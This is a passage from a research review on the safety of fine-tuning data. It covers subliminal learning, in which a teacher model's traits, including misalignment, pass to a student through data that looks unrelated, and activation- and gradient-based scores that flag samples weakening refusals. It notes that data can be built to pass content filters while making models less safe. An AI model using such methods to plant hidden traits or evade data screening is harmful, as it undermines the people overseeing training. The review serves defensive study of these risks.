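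Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why a shared start would matter. The argument is short in its simplest form. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through one small training step $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output on some unrelated prompts changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs on those prompts have then shifted by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, that step is

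$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two steps is

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, and it moves towards the trait unless the overlap is exactly zero. The subject of the prompts doesn't affect the sign. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, the gap between their outputs mostly reflects the different starting points, so the overlap is no longer a squared length and can have either sign.

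The theorem covers a single small step, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps on sampled text.

A dataset's origin matters because the two models must share a starting model for traits to pass between them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on samples that GPT-3 had written, so traits could pass. The Alpaca samples came from an OpenAI model and were used to train Meta's LLaMA, so traits probably could not pass this way. Diversity scores, harm flags and length checks don't show which model wrote the responses, but a team can ask the supplier and compare that model with its own starting model.

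### The paraphrase experiment

Numbers and mathematics are unusual training data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, March 2026) tested whether a trait could pass through ordinary sentences that a teacher model had to paraphrase without changing their meaning. The experiment used 1,000 sentences about subjects other than animals, such as a software update that improved a system's performance. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, was told that it loved a particular animal and paraphrased each sentence about 15 times.

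GPT-4o-mini scored every paraphrase for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed any that contained a word from a list of words related to the animal. For the two animals with the strongest results, a second judge, GPT-5-mini, checked samples of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2%. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. The table shows how much more often this copy named the animal than a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite.

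| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences that criticise the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

Only two of the five traits passed strongly from teacher to student. The most surprising result is in the last column. Students trained on thousands of sentences calling dolphins vicious developed a stronger preference for dolphins when a teacher with that preference had phrased the sentences. Paraphrases of the same sentences by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so the mention of dolphins alone can't explain the result.

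Gisler and colleagues tested only one model and only animal preferences, and no human systematically checked the paraphrases for accuracy. Their significance tests compare answers across 50 questions, which doesn't account for differences between training runs. The dolphin and eagle results are large enough that this probably doesn't matter, but the elephant and wolf results could easily be noise. The evidence that a model could pick up a safety problem this way, and not just a favourite animal, comes from the earlier experiments with misaligned teachers.

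### Is it an artifact of one fine-tuning method?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original table of parameters $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

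The rank $r$ is the width of the two narrow tables $A$ and $B$, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. The factor $\alpha$ controls the correction's size. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B at different ranks on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf 8.9% of the time.

| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
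| Student names the wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect was strongest at a middle rank and weaker at lower and higher ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters directly. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Dolphins showed no effect at any rank, although they had the strongest effect in the paraphrase experiment.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation starts. The figures in the table come from training and testing with Qwen's default prompt. At rank 32, testing the same student with no system prompt lowered the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on a trait.

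Calling the effect an artifact may be too strong. The most consistent results, including the misaligned students and the paraphrases, come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose its method, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation applies there. Cloud and colleagues also found a version of the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and their theorem doesn't assume LoRA. Full fine-tuning of a large model may still produce the effect, but too weakly to notice.

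Even if Nief and colleagues are completely right, their findings offer teams only limited reassurance. LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services, as they note, and many teams use the same system prompt in training and in the finished product. The effect is unreliable, but it can be large. With a different system prompt in both training and testing, the share of wolf answers in their experiment reached 97.9% at rank 8.

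A later study, Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), suggests that testing for one particular trait may miss part of the effect. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much the student's probability of giving each of the 30 possible answers rose. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of green more than that of emerald. The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of 900 tests, compared with the 3.3% expected by chance. In the other tests, the student moved most towards something else, often a related trait. Zhao and Zhong used rank-8 LoRA and a shared starting model throughout, so their results don't settle the dispute about LoRA.

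### Content and effect

These experiments use very different data, but the content check fails for the same basic reason in each. A content check reads a text $x$ and returns a verdict $h(x)$. The change in safety depends on more than the text:

$$\text{effect} = S\big(A(\theta_0, D)\big) - S(\theta_0)$$

Here $S$ is a measure of how unsafe a model is, such as its harmful-compliance rate, $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $D$ is the whole dataset and $A$ is the training procedure. The check does not take $\theta_0$ or $A$ as input, and it usually reads one sample at a time, without the rest of $D$.

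The same text can therefore have different effects. A set of numbers that passes on a preference for owls to one model may have no effect on a model from another family. The wolf numbers changed one model's answers greatly at rank 32 but hardly at all at rank 512. A check that examines only the numbers will give the same result every time, so even a very good one will be wrong in some cases.

A suitable tool can detect insecure code and false facts, and a team can at least count the lists and mathematical questions in its data. Filtered number sequences may contain nothing to detect, so the team has to rely on knowing where the data came from and on testing the tuned model. People can also deliberately build data that passes content filters and still makes a model less safe.

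Some researchers have started to examine directly how training samples affect a model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) prompts a classifier to judge whether fine-tuning on many samples like the one it is given would contribute to emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether samples of insecure code push a model's parameters in the same direction as the harmful answers it later gives.

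## Scoring samples by their predicted effect on the model

Unlike content checks, several newer methods run each sample through the starting model and use the resulting activations or gradients to predict how training on that sample would change the model. They compare each sample with examples of a behaviour the team wants to avoid. The filter that Choi and colleagues built also used activations, but it looked for samples that were unusual compared with the rest of the dataset.

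Researchers test such a score by ranking a dataset with it, then fine-tuning one copy of the model on the highest-scoring samples and another on the lowest-scoring. If the score works, the first copy should show more of the unwanted behaviour than a copy trained on random samples, and the second should show less.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a score of this kind for character traits. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one trait. The researchers worked mainly with three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). They used two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method for finding a vector has four steps:

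1. Someone gives the trait a name and a short description.
2. Software generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and the model answers both kinds.
3. The software averages the model's activations over the answers that show the trait and over those that don't. The first average minus the second is the persona vector $v$.
4. As a check, the researchers add the vector to the model's activations while it writes. With the evil vector added, the model starts to talk about unethical acts, so the direction influences behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

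To score a sample with instruction $x$ and response $y$, the model first writes its own answer $y'$ to the same instruction. If $a$ stands for the average activations over a response, the score, called the projection difference, is

$$\Delta(x, y) = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the trait's direction $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the model's own answer has activations (1, 2), it lies 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along that direction. A dataset response with activations (4, 3) lies 4.8 along it, so the sample's score is 4.8 − 2.2 = 2.6, and training on it should push the model towards the trait. If the model's own answer had also been at 4.8, the score would be zero, because the sample would teach the model little that it doesn't already do.

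Anthropic first tested the score on datasets designed to give a model bad traits. Models trained on one of them, a set of mathematics problems with wrong answers, became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. The scores, calculated before training, predicted well which datasets would produce which traits. But datasets designed to produce bad traits are probably easier to tell apart than the ordinary ones a team might choose between.

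LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, was a harder test. Models trained on its highest-scoring samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and the lowest-scoring samples usually had the opposite effect. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait, so scoring also picked out samples that affected the trait but that this filter had missed.

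Some samples that the filter missed were requests for romantic or sexual role-play, which scored high for sycophancy. Others were answers to underspecified requests, such as "Fix this" with the input missing, and these encouraged hallucination. A response that guesses at the missing text may teach the model to guess.

### A test by another group

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested the projection difference on four datasets: bad medical advice, extreme opinions, insecure code and wrong mathematics. They took the datasets, the two models and the judging method from Anthropic's project, so the test is only partly independent. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the samples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model, and had a judge model rate its answers for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

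Removing the highest-scoring samples substantially lowered the trait in every setting. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave Qwen an evil score of about 1, while training on a selected subset gave it a score roughly ten times as high.

Kowal and colleagues compared the projection difference with influence functions, an older, slower method that uses gradients to estimate how a model would change if one sample counted slightly more in training. For the evil trait in Qwen, the projection difference did better than influence functions on medical advice and opinions but was less reliable on mathematics. A simpler version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and scores only $v \cdot a(x, y)$. It sometimes failed completely to find the harmful mathematics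 samples.

Their derivation suggests a reason. It gets from the influence calculation to the projection difference by making some drastic simplifications. One of these amounts to assuming that a change in activations on one text carries over unchanged to every other text. That assumption is more plausible between a medical question and a question about revenge, which both ask for advice, than between an arithmetic problem about hair clips and the revenge question.

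On 1,000 samples, the vector filter took 57 seconds. The projection difference took 142 seconds, mostly because the model has to write an answer to every instruction. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting a compute-heavy preparatory calculation. The hypothetical team could therefore score its whole dataset for one trait in a few minutes, once it had the vector.

Kowal and colleagues also filtered a real dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations, in which people wrote the responses and about 2% to 3% of the entries are toxic. They started from a Qwen2-7B model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

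| Training data | Evil score (0–100) | Conversation benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| Full dataset | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by the vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The model trained on 5% of the data was as useful on this benchmark as the one trained on all of it, and its evil score stayed close to the starting model's low score. However, all the evil scores are close to zero, so there was little harm for the filter to prevent.

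### DataShield's compliance direction

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a score in *DataShield* to find samples that weaken refusals, which a persona vector for evil isn't designed to do. They first asked why a model trained on harmless data starts to answer harmful requests. The model may no longer recognise the requests as harmful, or it may recognise them but have become more willing to do whatever anyone asks.

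Their analysis of Llama-3-8B supports the second explanation. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups, but those on harmful prompts had moved far in the direction associated with complying. In the middle layers, the directions for harmfulness and compliance were almost at right angles, so activations can move along one without moving much along the other.

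DataShield measures how far each sample would push the model in the direction of compliance, in three steps.

Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts, each with one response that complies and one that refuses. At each layer of the model, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, then subtracted the average for refusals from the average for compliant responses. The difference is that layer's compliance direction.

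**The layer.** A model processes text through a stack of layers, and compliance is easier to see in some than in others. For each layer, the software measures how far every response lies along the compliance direction. If $B$ is the variation between the two groups' averages and $W$ is the variation within the groups, the layer's score is

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{B}{B + W}$$

This "compliance-aware score" is close to 1 if the two groups are far apart and each is tightly packed. For example, if refusals average 0 along the direction and harmful answers average 4, each group's average is 2 from the overall average. With a standard deviation of 1 in each group, $B$ is proportional to 2² = 4 and $W$ to 1² = 1, so the score is 0.8. With a standard deviation of 2, it would be 0.5. DataShield uses the layer with the highest score, which was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B.

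The last step computes the shift score, which has the same form as the projection difference but uses the compliance direction in place of the persona vector. A high score means that the dataset's response is more compliant than the model's own answer would be. To save time, Zhang and colleagues used the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would begin to answer, instead of generating the model's own answers.

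They defend this shortcut by showing that average shift scores correlate at above 0.9 with GPT-4's compliance ratings across a collection of datasets. But this is weaker evidence than the training runs, because each dataset came in two versions, one with accepting responses and one with refusals, and almost any score that can recognise a refusal would correlate highly in that test.

### What removing high-risk samples achieved

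Zhang and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests, mainly using DirectHarm4, a set of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 11.00% of the DirectHarm4 requests before fine-tuning. The table shows its compliance rates after training on 1,000 samples.

| Source | Random | Highest shift scores | Lowest shift scores |
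|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 26.25% | 47.00% | 0.75% |
| Dolly | 21.50% | 84.75% | 3.25% |

The ranking is clearly related to safety. The gap between its two ends is especially large on Dolly, where 1,000 samples are enough to make the model comply with five out of six requests.

A team that already has a dataset is more likely to delete the worst part of it than to keep only the best. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from each source, removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained on the other 8,000. The compliance rate on DirectHarm4 fell from 61.75% without filtering to 32.50% for Alpaca, and from 80.50% to 47.00% for Dolly. The filter prevented 58% of the increase over the starting model with Alpaca and 48% with Dolly, but the tuned models still complied three to four times as often as the starting model.

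The Alpaca results were better on two other benchmarks. The HarmBench score fell from 47.50% to 14.50% (9.50% before tuning), and the HEx-PHI score fell from 34.48% to 10.34% (7.93% before tuning). DirectHarm4 is the stricter test because it consists of requests that tuned models are particularly likely to answer.

The experiment did not include a run with 2,000 samples removed at random, but GradSafe, a weak alternative to DataShield, provides a rough substitute. Removing the 2,000 samples GradSafe ranked highest lowered the DirectHarm4 rate by only 3.50 points for Alpaca and 1.75 for Dolly, so reducing the dataset's size probably explains little of DataShield's improvement.

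### Llama Guard on the same samples

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the samples by the probability of harm that Llama Guard 3 assigned them, which allows a direct comparison between judging a sample's content and predicting its effect. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 Dolly samples that Llama Guard rated safest, Llama-3-8B had a harmful-compliance rate of 66.75%, compared with 37.00% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random samples. Taken at face value, this means that choosing samples at random would have been safer than keeping those with the cleanest content.

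The random figure is doubtful, though. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, trained the same three models on random Dolly samples in a very similar set-up and got much higher rates. (They are a different group from the one that wrote *From Macro to Micro*.)

| 1,000 Dolly samples | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safest by Llama Guard | 66.75% | 55.25% | 51.00% |
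| Random, according to Zhang and colleagues | 37.00% | 21.50% | 26.75% |
| Random, according to Li and colleagues | 55.25% | 54.00% | 50.50% |
| Rated riskiest by Llama Guard | 82.50% | 40.75% | 80.00% |

Compared with the second set of random results, the samples rated safest did about as much damage as random ones for two models and somewhat more for the third. This suggests that a low predicted probability of harm gave no protection on Dolly. For Llama-3.1, the samples rated safest did more damage than those rated riskiest.

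The result doesn't extend to every dataset. On Alpaca, training on the samples that Llama Guard rated safest left both Llama models at 18.75%, better than training on random samples. Qwen, at 27.50%, showed no such benefit. Llama Guard's high-risk ratings were also somewhat informative on Dolly, where two of the three models complied with at least 80% of harmful requests after training on the samples rated riskiest. For these two models, Llama Guard was better at identifying damaging samples than harmless ones.

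### LARF, SEAL and gradient-based scores

LARF, the method that Li and colleagues designed, also uses activations. It looks for the layer that has the most influence on refusals by making each layer's parameters 10% or 20% stronger or weaker. After every change, the model answers 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as ones about how to "kill time", and the software counts the refusals. At the layer where the count changes most, LARF compares each sample with the average for harmful answers and the average for refusals:

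$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $r$ is the sample's activations at its last token. LARF chose layer 13 in the Llama models and layer 18 in Qwen2.5, each one layer below DataShield's choice. These may be the same layers if the two groups number them differently. Such close agreement between two quite different procedures is some reassurance that the signal is real.

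Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, avoid choosing a direction at all. SEAL learns a weight $\sigma_i$ for each sample, such that a model trained on the weighted dataset $D$ also does well on a separate collection of safe responses:

$$\min_{\sigma}\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta^*(\sigma)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\sigma) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i \in D} \sigma_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

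Finding the exact best sample weights would require training a new model for every set of weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model side by side, one on both the dataset and a set of safe responses, and the other on the dataset alone. If the first copy fits a sample worse than the second, learning that sample probably conflicts with staying safe, so SEAL lowers its weight.

Gradient-based scores use the direction in which one sample would move the model's parameters. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on sample $i$ and $g_h$ the gradient of the loss $L_h$ on a set of harmful answers. After a small training step of size $\eta$ on the sample, the loss on the harmful answers is

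$$L_h(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_h(\theta) - \eta\, g_i \cdot g_h$$

If $g_i \cdot g_h$ is positive, training on the sample makes the harmful answers more likely. Bi-Anchoring, the gradient method of He, Xia and Henderson, compares each sample's gradient with those of harmful and safe examples, using only the first ten tokens of the response. GradSafe doesn't use the response and instead calculates a gradient for the instruction followed by the word "Sure".

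The table shows the rates Zhang and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B on DirectHarm4 after each method removed 2,000 of 10,000 samples. The last two columns give the time each method took to rank Alpaca data, as reported in the two papers, which used different hardware. The times from Zhang and colleagues are for 10,000 samples.

| Method | Alpaca | Dolly | Time, Zhang and colleagues | Time, Li and colleagues |
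|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 61.75% | 80.50% | – | – |
| GradSafe | 58.25% | 78.75% | 6.5 hours, 1 GPU | 5.3 hours, 1 GPU |
| Bi-Anchoring | 52.00% | 71.50% | 3.5 hours, 1 GPU | 3 hours, 4 GPUs |
| SEAL | 42.50% | 53.75% | 40 hours, 2 GPUs | 6 hours, 8 GPUs |
| LARF | 39.50% | 50.25% | 10 minutes, 1 GPU | 30 minutes, 1 GPU |
| DataShield | 32.50% | 47.00% | 30 minutes, 1 GPU | – |

The two activation-based methods are the fastest and most effective here. LARF comes within 7 points of DataShield on Alpaca and within about 3 on Dolly. A competitor ran that comparison, so LARF's result is the more trustworthy of the two.

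Both papers found that GradSafe's ranking of Alpaca samples was reversed for Llama-3.1. According to Li and colleagues, the 1,000 samples it rated riskiest left the model at 7.50%, and the 1,000 it rated safest left it at 41.00%. GradSafe doesn't use the response in its scoring, so it can't detect when a harmless response weakens refusals.

Gradient scores may also favour samples that are laid out like the harmful examples, whatever they are about. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. Gradients for different benchmarks with the same kind of format had a similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while the similarity for the same questions with different kinds of format was about zero.

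This may be less of an error for safety than it seems, because He and colleagues found that layout alone can change how much a sample weakens refusals. Kim and colleagues also studied question-answering tasks rather than refusals. But a team that uses a gradient score should still check whether the selected samples are mostly lists.

### Long answers and open-ended questions

The activation methods also find lists. Li and colleagues examined the 1,000 Alpaca samples that LARF ranked as riskiest and safest for each model.

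| Alpaca samples | Average response | Lists per 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 138 tokens | 276 |
| Riskiest, Llama-3-8B | 354 tokens | 516 |
| Riskiest, Llama-3.1-8B | 349 tokens | 872 |
| Riskiest, Qwen2.5-7B | 333 tokens | 558 |
| Safest, all three models | 26 to 48 tokens | 4 or 5 |

DataShield's high-risk Dolly samples had longer responses than its low-risk ones. They included more brainstorming and open questions, while the low-risk group was mostly classification, information extraction and answering from a given text. In a typical low-risk sample, the question is whether cats have wings and the response is that they don't. The high-risk examples that Zhang and colleagues print include a warm reflection on parenthood and instructions for faking a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb. A careful reader might have flagged the fever instructions as mildly dishonest,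 but the reflection on parenthood would pass a content policy check.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals are usually short, so training on long answers made up of points trains the model out of that habit. This fits He and colleagues' tentative explanation for the effect of lists. But a filter that removes the riskiest samples may also remove many of the best ones, because in the training comparisons by length, the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses produced a much more helpful model than the 1,000 shortest.

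The conflict also makes the lowest harmful-compliance rates harder to interpret. Llama-3.1's rate fell from 11.00% to 0.75% after training on the Alpaca samples that DataShield ranked safest. The model may have become better at refusing, or it may have learned to give very short answers. If it answered a request for a phishing email with one useless line, a judge would probably count that as safe. Neither paper measured how useful these models were.

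Li and colleagues measured usefulness after removing the riskiest 2,000 of 10,000 samples from datasets for programming, medical questions and mathematics. Performance stayed within about one percentage point of the result for random removal. These tasks have definite answers, so they don't show what a general assistant would lose if a team deleted its long, open-ended samples. The safety gains were also small. The share of DirectHarm4 answers that received GPT-4o's worst rating fell by 0 to 6 points. On the medical dataset, it fell by less than one point for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B and by 6 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Zhang and colleagues didn't test usefulness after filtering.

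Neither paper compares its score with ranking samples by response length or by whether the response is a list, so it's unclear how much of the benefit a team could get from word counts alone, without using a model's activations.

### Repeated values in the tables

The DataShield preprint reports harmful-compliance rates that can't all be right. Training on SEAL's top-ranked 1,000 samples gives exactly the same rate as training on its bottom-ranked 1,000 in 16 of 18 comparisons. The LARF paper has the same fault in all 18, and nearly all the values match between the two papers, so Zhang and colleagues may have copied them. These rates can't be used to judge SEAL.

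In the filtering experiment on Dolly, the GradSafe rates for Llama-3 are identical to those for Qwen2.5 on all three benchmarks. Llama-3's rates with Bi-Anchoring are also identical to Qwen2.5's rates with no filter. For each of the three models, the random samples from Alpaca produce the same HEx-PHI rate as those from Dolly. Judging by the starting rates, one of the two papers seems to have swapped the names of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1.

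The filtering results for Llama-3.1 show no such repetition, which makes them the best to rely on, although they come from the method's designers. LARF's results in both papers point in the same direction as DataShield's, so the general approach is probably sound, but DataShield's exact percentages need independent replication.

### The choice of trait and the choice of model

These methods find only the kinds of change that someone has chosen to look for. GPT-4o typically kept refusing harmful requests after training on insecure code, so a compliance direction might miss the samples that made it misaligned. Similarly, a vector for evil might miss lists and mathematics problems that weaken refusals. A team could run several vectors with little extra computation, but it would still have to think of each trait in advance. None of these experiments included number sequences from a misaligned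 teacher, where the harm is hardest to detect from the text.

The scores also have no natural cut-off. DataShield and LARF remove a fixed 20% of samples, regardless of how many are damaging. For the hypothetical team, this would mean deleting 200 of 1,000 samples. The team could first read the 50 highest-scoring samples, then train one model without the top 200 and another without a random 200, and compare the models' refusals and ordinary answers.

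Scores may not carry over from one model to another. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are closely related, but LARF's riskiest Alpaca samples include 516 lists for one and 872 for the other, so the two selections must differ considerably. Shen and colleagues, however, report that they could learn SEAL's ranking on one model and use it to choose data for another.

The directions seem fairly stable over one model's training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo-3 and Apertus-8B and found that they could generally still steer the finished chat versions. This is evidence about steering, not about scoring data. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which used persona vectors to audit two open models, leaves open whether its findings transfer to other models or survive fine-tuning.

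A team that fine-tunes a closed model through a commercial service can't see its activations or gradients. It could score the samples with an open model instead, but it would have to assume that the scores carry over to the closed one. The provider has the access these methods need, and Shen and colleagues suggest that providers use SEAL to screen the data customers upload.

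## What dataset builders and fine-tuning services do in practice

A few dataset builders and most large fine-tuning services publish some account of how they check training data. The Apertus project, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe methods such as licence checks, keyword lists, people reading samples, and classifiers. They don't mention the newer method of scoring samples by their predicted effect on the model. Two of the companies also test the tuned model before a customer can use it.

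### How the Apertus project filtered its instruction data

Apertus is a family of open language models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes a fine-tuning dataset of about four million samples, which is thousands of times larger than the hypothetical team's. (The text gives 3.8 million, but the sources listed in its table add up to 4.18 million.)

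The builders removed samples whose licences didn't allow redistribution and commercial use. They read samples from each candidate source, looking for made-up facts, incoherent or overlong responses, and repetitive patterns. They also searched for names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic", so that the model wouldn't learn to claim another company had made it. This keyword filter, like Alpaca's word list, is unrelated to safety.

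Their account of this dataset doesn't mention a diversity score, a harm classifier or a minimum length. To get a good mixture, they went through eight versions and evaluated each on benchmarks, the resource-intensive method that a diversity score is supposed to replace.

They searched the training data for benchmark questions, a check that the hypothetical team's report lacks. When the software finds a run of eight tokens that a sample shares with a benchmark question, it adds up their overlaps of five tokens or more and removes the sample if these cover over half of the question. The search found hundreds of translated benchmark problems, because a mathematical formula looks the same in English and Urdu. A small team also needs this check if it plans to judge a dataset by benchmark results, since training on the questions inflates a model's scores.

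The project also tested what two of its filters cost. It fine-tuned an unfinished 8-billion-parameter Apertus on Tülu 3, a public instruction mixture, before and after filtering. Removing benchmark questions made almost no difference. Removing samples with unsuitable licences as well lowered the average over 13 benchmark scores from 46.6% to 43.5%. (The averages printed in the text, 0.443 and 0.417, are the same as the table's figures for a single benchmark.)

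Nearly all of that drop comes from two versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The score on the stricter version fell from 51.3% to 25.3%, while the average of the other 11 scores barely changed, from 45.5% to 45.6%. The licence filter may have removed the samples that taught the model how to answer that type of question. There seems to have been only one training run per dataset version, so the smaller differences mean little, but a halved score is unlikely to be due to chance. A filter that ignores quality can still remove one useful kind of sample, and an average over many benchmarks can hide the resulting drop.

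### Testing a classifier against volunteers' labels

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project chose a classifier. Volunteers labelled a subset of the data, and the researchers tested several models against those labels. The best model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, then labelled the complete dataset.

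Coles and colleagues present this as part of preparing the instruction dataset, but the technical report they cite describes using the classifier on prompts for a later stage, in which the model learns from answers scored for quality. The classifier also rated prompts for ideological controversy, not harm, on a scale from 0, for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", to 3, for questions whose answers depend on a person's values. Controversy and harm overlap only partly. The report's examples of controversial prompts include a request to flood forums with misleading claims about vaccines, which a harm classifier should flag, and a question about how the Russian conflict can end, which it shouldn't.

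The project tried four models with four versions of the classification prompt and measured accuracy against 800 labels from volunteers. The same procedure would work just as well for harm flags.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.4% | 68.2% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.0% | 71.5% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.0% | 72.4% | 59.3% | 70.6% |
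| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 65.6% | 60.6% | 62.3% |

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Each model scored between 71.4% and 73.4% with its best prompt, but changing the prompt could lower Qwen2.5-VL's score by 13 points and Llama's by 12. A team that tried only the third prompt would have concluded that three of these models were barely usable.

The winner's lead is too small to show that it is more accurate. Every figure for the first three models corresponds to a whole number of items out of 214, so the test set probably had 214 prompts with three or four labels each. In that case, the winner classified 157 correctly, the best versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Llama got 155 and 154, and the margin of error on an accuracy of 73% is about 6 points either way. The winner's accuracy is probably also a little too high, because the project seems to have used the same labels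 to pick the best of 16 combinations and to report its accuracy.

The volunteers disagreed so often that even an excellent classifier couldn't get close to 100% accuracy on their labels, so 73% is better than it looks. Two volunteers gave the same label 66% of the time, and they were unanimous on only 52% of items. If they chose between two labels and used both equally often, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, so 66% is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A team that finds similar disagreement about what counts as harmful should rewrite its policy before trying another model.

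Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake the classifier makes. The finished collection has 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 others, so about 16% are controversial. The classifier flagged a smaller share than that, because the project added some controversial prompts from other sources. If it had been wrong about 27% of prompts of each kind, it would have flagged at least 27% of the collection. So either it mostly errs by missing controversial prompts, or the volunteers' sample was harder than the rest of the data. If 16% of the sample had been controversial, a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 84%, higher than all 16 combinations.

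These errors probably did little damage, because the project sent flagged prompts to a separate training process instead of deleting them. In that process, a model rated possible answers against a charter of 11 principles. The project also added prompts from a collection made for studying toxicity. Controversial prompts that the classifier missed still went through the ordinary process. But when a harm classifier misses a harmful sample, the harmful response stays in the training data, so screening for harm requires a better classifier than this one.

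### Doing the same for harm flags

A team could copy the procedure almost exactly. Two or three people would label some of the team's own samples under the written policy, and the team would measure how often they agree. It would then test several models and prompts on half of the labeled samples and measure how well the best combination performs on the other half.

The difficulty is that harmful samples are rare. If 2% of the team's 1,000 samples are harmful, then 200 samples chosen at random will include about four, which is far too few to estimate recall. The number of harmful samples needed to measure a recall of $r$ to within $m$ either way, with 95% confidence, is roughly

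$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{m^2}$$

Estimating a recall of 74% with a margin of 10 points requires 74 harmful samples, several times as many as the dataset contains. The team would have to take them from a collection such as BeaverTails, preferably ones that resemble its own data in subject and style. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, because nearly all of the team's own samples are harmless.

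The team would learn more from even a rough test of this kind than from a published benchmark score, which reflects someone else's data and policy. Such a test also takes less work than it seems, since the Apertus volunteers provided only 800 labels in total.

### What Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon check

Commercial services let customers upload a dataset and fine-tune a model that they can't download. Microsoft describes the most complete set of checks. According to the November 2025 version of its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. The customer isn't charged and receives a message listing the types of harm found. Microsoft's example message doesn't identify the harmful samples, so a customer with a 1,000-sample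 dataset would have to search for them.

If the data passes, the service trains the model and then tests it in simulated conversations for the same four types of harm. When the rate of harmful answers is too high, the customer can't deploy the model and again isn't charged. Customers can't change the thresholds.

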